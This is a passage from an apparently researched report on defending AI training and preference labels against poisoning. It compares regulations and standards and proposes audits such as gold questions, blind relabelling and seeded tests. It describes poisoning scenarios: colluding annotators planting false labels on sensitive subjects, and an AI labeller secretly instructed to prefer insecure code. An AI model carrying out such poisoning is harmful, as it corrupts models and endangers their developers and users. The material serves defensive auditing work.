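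The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises this part of the EU AI Act as requiring measures, tailored to the system's risks, against attacks that include data and model poisoning. Under the legal text, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work. It's unclear whether this covers a vendor's annotator, who is a third party to the system's provider but has permission to enter labels. The AICPA's phrase about unauthorised manipulation has the same ambiguity. Article 15 also requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate" and doesn't specify who the attacker must be, so a court or regulator would probably include dishonest annotators. A provider could still argue that some measures weren't appropriate for its system.

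These rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, more than a year later than planned, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards that will explain how to comply. Those standards could define "to the best extent possible" in measurable terms or leave each provider to interpret it.

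Even then, the duties will fall mainly on the company that provides the high-risk system. Most preference labels go into general-purpose models, which have separate rules in the Act. The Act is likely to affect data vendors through their contracts, because it requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. Many providers of standalone systems will assess their own compliance instead of hiring an outside body. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance aid from a German research institute, suggests what the evidence might look like, with yes-or-no items on whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness test reports. The error rates and test results could both be excellent even if the system had a hidden backdoor.

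### How the texts compare

The table shows what each text contributes on labels. "Audited" means that someone independent normally checks compliance.

| Text | Names poisoning | Names annotation | Requires measured label accuracy | Requires adversarial testing | Independently audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Yes | Yes, in the auditing guidelines | Measurement of data accuracy, with no set level | Yes, with poisoning as one example | Possible, but not guaranteed by STAR for AI |
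| ISO/IEC 42001 | In its guidance | In its guidance | The company sets its own quality requirements | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Not its focus | Yes | Provides measures, with no set level | No | Not usually |
| AIUC-1 | Not its focus | Not its focus | No | Yes, of agents | Yes |
| NIST texts | Yes | Treats labels as something an attacker may control | No | No, as voluntary guidance | No |
| CISA and partners | Yes | Not its focus | No | No | No |
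| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes | Yes | Few errors "to the best extent possible" | Not by name | Only for some systems |

### Whether the new standards close the gap

AI-specific standards arguably do protect label integrity, at least when a buyer combines them. Birch could ignore dishonest annotators under ISO 27001 because nobody required it to consider them. An auditor who has read the AI Controls Matrix or NIST's taxonomy can now point to a recognised threat and ask why the vendor has not considered it. Placing the main duty on the buyer also makes sense, because the buyer can compare several vendors' labels and knows where a false label would do the most harm. The vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its labelling, report accuracy using the measures in ISO/IEC 5259, and leave the buyer to test for poisoning under AIS-05.

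Defenders could add that no standard should set a single maximum error rate. A limit of 2% would be far too lax for labels on drug doses and meaningless for labels on which poem is better. A standard that requires each company to set suitable limits can cover both.

That argument is persuasive about error rates but doesn't explain why the standards leave out any measure of detection. If two buyers each plant 100 false labels in their data, one buyer's checks might find 60 and the other's only three. Both buyers could still run a process to detect poisoning continuously and show an auditor the logs, so DSP-21 as written wouldn't distinguish between them. AIS-05 might lead both to run the test, but it doesn't set a pass mark or require them to disclose the result. A standard could require companies to measure and disclose their own detection rate without setting a universal minimum, but none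 of the texts in the table clearly does.

Combining the standards also has a practical weakness, because they apply to different companies. The vendor's auditor sees the labelling process but not the model. The buyer's auditor sees a finished dataset without meeting the annotators, so each auditor could reasonably assume that the other had examined the labels. The new standards make it much harder to claim ignorance of poisoning and give buyers better contract language. But they mostly require companies to have a process, so a buyer who wants to know whether that process works will have to ask for results.

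### Adoption by data vendors

Evidence of adoption comes mainly from companies that make or use AI agents, such as Cursor and KPMG, neither of which sells training labels as its main business. In August 2026 Cursor, a coding company, added AIUC-1, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to the SOC 2 report it already listed, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. KPMG has announced that it is the first Big Four accounting firm with an AI capability certified under AIUC-1.

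Adoption of AI-specific standards among data vendors is poorly documented. Vendors' marketing still relies heavily on SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which suggests that customers ask for these. ISO/IEC 42001 is the most likely to spread next, because it resembles ISO 27001, which many vendors already hold, it recognises data providers as a role, and the SIG questionnaire now refers to it. However, a vendor could limit its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the AI features of its annotation software. A buyer who receives one should check that its scope includes the production of labels, and ask which data quality requirements the vendor set for itself.

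## What an assessment of label integrity would contain

Companies had to guard against false records long before anyone sold training labels. A bookkeeper needs access to the books, and can use that access to record a payment that was never made. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the usual defences into a model for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error. That October, four organisations sponsored a workshop in response, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

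The Clark-Wilson model suits labels because it is concerned with people who already have permission to change the data.

### The Clark-Wilson model applied to labels

In the model, staff can change important records only through controlled transactions, which are approved procedures that keep the records consistent and log every change. A clerk can't overwrite an account balance, for example, but can post an entry that moves $500 from one account to another. For labels, nobody would edit a rating in the database. A reviewer who disagrees with a rating of 3 would add a second rating under their own name, and the original would remain unchanged.

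The model also requires separation of duties. If one person orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the invoice, nobody can invent a purchase alone. A vendor can likewise assign labelling, review and release to different people. Clark and Wilson knew that colluding employees could get around this, so they suggested picking people at random for each step, so that two conspirators couldn't count on handling the same transaction.

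A company must also compare its records with the outside world, for instance by counting the stock in its warehouse. Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB (2021), describes an auditor who copies a client's inventory data without error but then has reason to doubt the data, because some purchase dates don't match the original documents.

This comparison is the hardest part to apply to labels, because a preference on a matter of taste can't be checked against an outside fact. The nearest substitute is a rating from a second person who hasn't seen the first.

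Clark and Wilson also treat data from outside the system as unverified until an approved procedure has checked it and either accepted or rejected it. Under this rule, an annotator's rating is unverified when it arrives, even if the annotator has a valid account.

### The parts of an assessment

An assessment built on these ideas could have eight parts. The table shows which of five cases each part mainly addresses: (1) an outside intruder, (2) an administrator who changes labels, (3) one dishonest annotator, (4) a colluding group or subcontractor, and (5) a compromised tool or AI labeller. The combination is a proposal, though people have tried several of the parts.

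| Part | Evidence the buyer requests | Main cases | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy commitment | Contract limits, with separate ones for sensitive subjects | 3, 4, 5 | Proposed |
| Record for every label | Who and what produced the label, and all later edits | 1, 2, 5 | Partly tried |
| Individual judgements | Every rating, including those the consensus rule discarded | 2, 3, 4 | Tried by NVIDIA |
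| Random assignment and limits on shares | Logs of who received which items | 3, 4 | Proposed as a contract term |
| Gold questions held by the buyer | Permission to insert questions, and the answers to them | 3, 5 | Gold questions tried, control by the buyer proposed |
| Blind relabelling | The items, for a second source to label | All five | Tried in research |
| Identity checks | Hiring and login records for a sample of annotators | 3, 4 | Partly tried |
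| Seeded test | Senior consent, and records of what the vendor caught | All five | Tried in a forensic laboratory, proposed for labels |

### Commitments and records

A vendor might promise that independent experts will reject no more than 5% of labels overall, and no more than 5% on any of six sensitive subjects that the buyer chooses. The overall limit alone would allow all 250 labels on password storage in a delivery of 100,000 to be false. For questions of taste, the limit should apply to the rate of disagreement and allow for how often honest people disagree. A dishonest insider could see from a published list which subjects the buyer will check, so the buyer should also check a few unlisted ones.

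The record for each label should include an annotator code, the subcontractor, the versions of the tool and instructions, any suggestion from a model, and every later edit. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, count people who label data among its creators and compare AI supply chains with food. Food manufacturers track the batch numbers of their ingredients, so if one ingredient is contaminated, they can recall only the affected products. If a labeling tool was faulty for two weeks, a buyer should likewise be able to withdraw only the labels made with it in that period.

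A recall drill would test the vendor's labelling records. The buyer picks an annotator at random, gives the vendor one working day to list everything that person labelled or reviewed, and compares the list with its own files. The buyer can also pick 50 delivered labels and ask for the full history of each.

*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised labelling market, would make later changes to labels easier to detect. Three to five annotators label each item, and each first submits a code that commits them to an answer without revealing it. In a typical scheme of this kind, software computes the code from the label and a secret random number. Without the random number, anyone could work out the label by trying the few possible ratings. After everyone has committed, they reveal their labels, and an altered label no longer matches its code. Annotators can't copy one another's submissions,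 but they can still agree on an answer beforehand. A vendor could get much of the benefit by sending the buyer each day's codes that evening.

None of this helps if the tool records the wrong rating at entry. The buyer's staff could test for that by writing down a list of ratings, entering them through ordinary annotator accounts and comparing the delivered file with the list. The items should include sensitive subjects, since a corrupted tool might record wrong ratings only on those.

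An assessment could also compare labels with the annotators' written reasons for them. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compare two answers, mark whether each leaks private information, and explain their preference. An AI model then looks for contradictions between the explanation and the recorded labels, without judging which answer is better. This could expose a misclick or a rating that someone changed afterwards, but not a dishonest annotator who writes a reason to fit the false label.

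The buyer should also receive every individual rating and recompute the consensus. If the results differ from the delivered labels, someone has changed either a label or the rule.

### Who labels which items

Random assignment makes collusion less reliable, and the buyer can use the vendor's logs to check whether assignment was random. Suppose 50 annotators share 10,000 items, with three annotators on each item. There are 1,225 possible pairs of annotators, and each item has three pairs, so a pair should share about 24 items on average. If two people share 300, the vendor should explain why. There may be a legitimate reason, such as that they are the only two annotators who speak Finnish.

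Limits on each party's share of the labels are simpler to enforce. If each item has three annotators and no more than one can come from any subcontractor, a dishonest subcontractor can't win a majority vote on its own. The buyer could also limit each annotator to 5% of the ratings on a sensitive subject. Both rules will slow specialist work, where a vendor may have only a handful of qualified people. In those subjects, the buyer may do better to accept a smaller pool and relabel more of its work.

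### Gold questions that the buyer controls

Gold questions work better if annotators can't tell them from ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds with 90 people on the research site Prolific. One kind contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option. The others were real comparisons from a preference dataset, chosen because a reward model was very certain of the answer. The real comparisons produced a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining items between people who got every gold question right and people who missed at least one.

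The same paper also shows mathematically that adding gold questions helps less when annotators know about the test, because they can reduce their effort until they only just pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions, rather than exponentially, as it would if their effort were fixed. Going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the variance by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

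*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. An annotator who produces 2,500 labels would get 50. According to the paper, workers also notice and flag recurring questions from a small pool. The buyer therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, and should withhold the answers from the vendor so that nobody there can leak them.

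These results mainly concern people who want to save effort. The choice of subjects matters more than the total number of questions for catching someone who lies about one subject. A buyer could put five of the 50 questions on each of six sensitive subjects and spread the other 20 over everything else. If password storage were one of the six, an annotator who always prefers insecure storage would get all five of its questions wrong. An honest annotator who makes independent errors 5% of the time would have about a one in three million chance of doing the same. Errors aren't always independent, though, and someone who misread the guidelines could miss all five in good faith.

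### Relabelling without seeing the first answer

In blind relabelling, the buyer gives a sample of items and the instructions, but not the labels, to its own experts or a different vendor. Researchers already do this. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabelled 300 items without seeing the original labels or one another's decisions. Exact agreement was only 67%, even with four possible labels and a written guide.

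A buyer might relabel 2,000 of its 100,000 items, with 100 from each of the six sensitive subjects and 1,400 from the rest. If all the labels on password storage were false and the experts recognized only one in five as false, they would still reject about 20 of the 100, compared with about five in a subject with 5% honest errors.

Using software to look for wrong labels can save money, but it can miss most of them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested this on a benchmark of scanned documents. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. A standard automated method estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The method relies on a model trained on the labels being audited. Where labels were wrong in the same way, the model had learned the errors as correct answers. Colluders would produce errors like these on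 purpose, so the second source must not have learned from the first.

An independent AI judge avoids that problem, but the number of "wrong" labels then depends heavily on who decides. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited part of HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors. With three judges, 118 errors were confirmed by at least two and 38 by all three. A vendor could therefore fairly object to a penalty based on one judge. The contract should name the second source in advance and set the limit on disagreement using a trial batch.

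### Honest disagreement and malice

Honest annotators can also disagree systematically with their colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in annotators' state as they work might shift their preferences in the same direction. A team tired from a night shift could therefore be mistaken for colluders.

Even without such patterns, a buyer who makes enough comparisons will flag some honest annotators by chance. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the consensus 37% of the time, the rate of disagreement between researchers and annotators that Wu noted for one dataset. If the buyer investigates anyone who disagrees on at least 14 of 20 items in a subject, an honest annotator would reach that threshold about 0.28% of the time. Across 100 honest annotators compared on ten subjects each, the buyer would flag about three of the 1,000 results.

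A flag should therefore lead to more checking before any punishment. The vendor could have other people relabel the items blind, see whether the annotator's colleagues on the same shift show the same pattern, and ask the annotator to explain a few ratings. In the meantime, the buyer can leave the disputed labels out of training without having to prove malice. The annotator shouldn't lose pay over an unresolved suspicion.

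### Identity checks without constant surveillance

Annotators may sell their accounts or share them with relatives, in which case background checks cover the wrong person. Login records can show an account in use in two distant cities within an hour, or five accounts on one computer, though that computer may belong to a household where several people do this work. The vendor could hold short video calls with a random sample of 30 annotators, check their documents and ask each to work through a comparison in their claimed field. AI can now imitate a face and a voice, so how an annotator handles the comparison is probably better evidence than the video itself.

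Workers have good reason to resist more than this. Mercor already faces lawsuits over the monitoring of contractors' computers and the use of recorded interviews. Continuous screen recording would also add little evidence about honesty, because a false rating looks the same on screen as a sincere one. The buyer needs only a stable code for each annotator, while the vendor or an outside accountant keeps the names. The vendor should tell annotators what it checks and how long it keeps the results.

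### Planting false labels

A seeded test measures how well the vendor's checks catch deliberate falsification. With the consent of a senior executive at the vendor, the buyer plants false labels and counts how many the vendor finds. Companies authorise penetration tests of their own systems in much the same way.

Only two or three people at the vendor should know about the test. They recruit a few annotators, who enter false ratings from a prepared list during ordinary work. In other versions, an administrator changes finished labels, two annotators from one subcontractor give the same false answers, or an AI labeller receives a hidden instruction to prefer insecure code. An outside accountant holds the list of planted labels and, after a month, compares it with the labels the vendor corrected or reported.

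The buyer then removes every planted label before training, including the ones the vendor missed. Each label needs an identifier that stays with it through the consensus step, or the buyer could poison its own model. The cooperating annotators also need written protection, so that nobody dismisses them for following the list.

A vendor that catches all 20 planted labels may have been lucky. For a true detection rate of *p*, the chance of a perfect score is *p*²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. A vendor with a detection rate below 86% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so 86% is the 95% lower confidence bound. The bound drops to 78% if the vendor catches 19, 54% if it catches 15 and 30% if it catches 10. To support a claimed detection rate of 95%, the vendor would have to catch 59 out of 59.

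These figures treat each planted label as a separate trial. If one annotator entered all 20 and the vendor found them by noticing that annotator, the test had one success, which supports a lower bound of 5%. A better design has 20 separate schemes, with different people and subjects. The result also applies only to the mix of attacks tested. If three of the 20 schemes involved a faulty tool and the vendor caught all three, the lower bound for faulty tools would be 37%.

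Along with the detection rate, the accountant should report how many honest annotators the vendor flagged in the same month and how many false labels each cooperating annotator entered before the vendor intervened.

### Lessons from a forensic laboratory

There is little public evidence that data vendors run such tests, but forensic laboratories have faced a similar problem. Their analysts take regular proficiency tests and usually know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual, as *Blind testing in firearms* explains. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping fake cases into its analysts' ordinary work. It had submitted 973 by the end of 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51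 as tests.

Houston's test cases had known answers, so they resemble gold questions more than false labels. They show that an organisation can keep tests secret for years, but not that reviewers would catch a saboteur.

Anyone planning a seeded test can learn from what gave away the 51 recognised cases. Some forms had neater handwriting than is usual for police officers. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers went into the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. In a labelling test, the equivalents might be unusually polished explanations, a burst of false ratings within an hour, or the same planted item reaching two reviewers who sit together.

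The laboratory's quality staff, who were separate from the analysts, responded by disguising their handwriting and using real drug evidence the police had planned to destroy. They also submitted requests in police officers' names, with the officers' permission. Analysts got a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and paid $1 for a wrong guess. The reward helped the laboratory improve its tests, though it also made analysts more alert to them. A vendor could copy the reward, and should report recognised tests separately from the false labels its ordinary checks caught.

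### Scoring the results

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) gives a rubric for scoring 62 security controls from 0 to 3. Label audits score 0 if there are none, 1 for occasional checks, 2 for quality checks on samples and 3 for systematic quality checks. For supplier vetting, questionnaires alone score 1 and periodic re-review scores 3. The paper's threat model includes an insider with permission to handle training data.

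The rubric lists label audits only among its controls for computer vision, although buyers of preference labels need them at least as much. It also scores how organised the checking is, so a vendor whose systematic checks caught two of 20 planted schemes could still earn a 3. A buyer could fix this by reserving the top score for vendors that disclose a detection rate from a seeded test.

The framework's scoring method is worth copying because a defence scores no higher than its weakest mandatory control. A 0 for label audits can't be hidden in a total of 98%, as it could be in a questionnaire. But the buyer should make only a few controls mandatory. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five software projects they studied got the worst possible rating against all 54 attack techniques, and improving some of the controls didn't change the ratings.

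### Who should test and report

A vendor and buyer can choose among four kinds of report.

| Form | What the buyer receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 with processing integrity and a label-accuracy commitment | An opinion on controls, with a list of tests | Many customers can use it | No independent measurement of the labels |
| SOC 2 with added criteria | The same, plus an opinion on extra subject matter | Can cover the accuracy figures themselves | Needs suitable criteria and more work |
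| Agreed-upon procedures | Factual findings, with no opinion | The buyer can specify the exact tests | Only as good as the chosen procedures |
| The buyer's own audit | Whatever the contract lets it see | The buyer knows what its model will do | No independent party, and every buyer repeats the work |

AICPA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019) explains that a SOC 2 auditor can also examine additional subject matter against additional criteria. This could include a vendor's past error rates, if the auditor has suitable criteria for judging them. AICPA's *Criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity* (2024) provides criteria from 2020 that it describes as suitable for this kind of work.

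These criteria also allow an accountant to report on a purchased dataset directly. In an example from EY's *AICPA issues criteria for describing a set of data* (2020), a company hires an accountant to examine its policyholder data and uses the report to persuade a reinsurer to lower its price. A data vendor could use such a report to justify a higher price for its labels. But the criteria concern whether the description of the data is complete and accurate, so a vendor that truthfully described 40% of its labels as unreliable could meet them. The buyer would still need to set its own limits on unreliable labels.

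Agreed-upon procedures are probably the best fit for a first assessment. An accountant carries out specific steps and reports what happened without giving an opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) explains that under US rules the party hiring the accountant must accept that the procedures suit their purpose, and that the accountant can help design them. The buyer can hire the accountant, which prevents the vendor from choosing easy tests.

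The procedures must have results that someone else could verify. The international rules, IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), cover non-financial subjects but do not allow opinions in the findings. The accountant could agree to count how many of the 20 schemes on the sealed list the vendor reported by March 31, but not to determine whether the labels are honest. The accountant may use outside experts, such as programmers who relabel code, after evaluating their competence and objectivity.

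An outside accountant can also help protect trade secrets. Vendors may not want customers to learn which subcontractors they use, what they pay or how their fraud checks work. The accountant can inspect these records and report only the result, such as that 48 of 50 label histories were complete. This also protects the vendor's other customers, whose projects might appear in the same logs. The buyer should still insist on knowing how much of its data each subcontractor labelled, even if the subcontractors are named only as A, B and C.

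### What it would cost

Rechecking every label is rarely practical. The label review in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* took seven annotators about two years. The parts of the assessment described above use samples, so they need much less labour.

A delivery of 100,000 comparisons with three ratings each takes 50,000 hours to label if each rating takes ten minutes. If 120 annotators do 2,500 ratings each, giving everyone 50 gold questions adds 1,000 hours. Relabelling 2,000 comparisons once adds about 333 hours. Together, these checks add about 2.7% to the labelling time, but they may add more to the cost because the experts who relabel may charge several times the ordinary rate.

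Staff to run the tests could cost more than the extra labels. At the Houston laboratory, five people share the work alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time employees. Supplies for most sections cost little, but the blood samples for toxicology cost nearly $29,000 in 2018. The laboratory aimed to make test cases 5% of its monthly work and extended the programme across its sections over several years.

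A large AI developer can afford two employees for this, but a start-up that buys 5,000 labels probably can't. The start-up could still ask for individual ratings and full label histories, which the vendor can easily provide if its system already stores them. It could also have one trusted expert relabel 100 items on the subject it worries about most. Several small buyers could share the cost of a seeded test at a vendor they all use, because the test mostly measures how the vendor checks its annotators, whoever the customer is.
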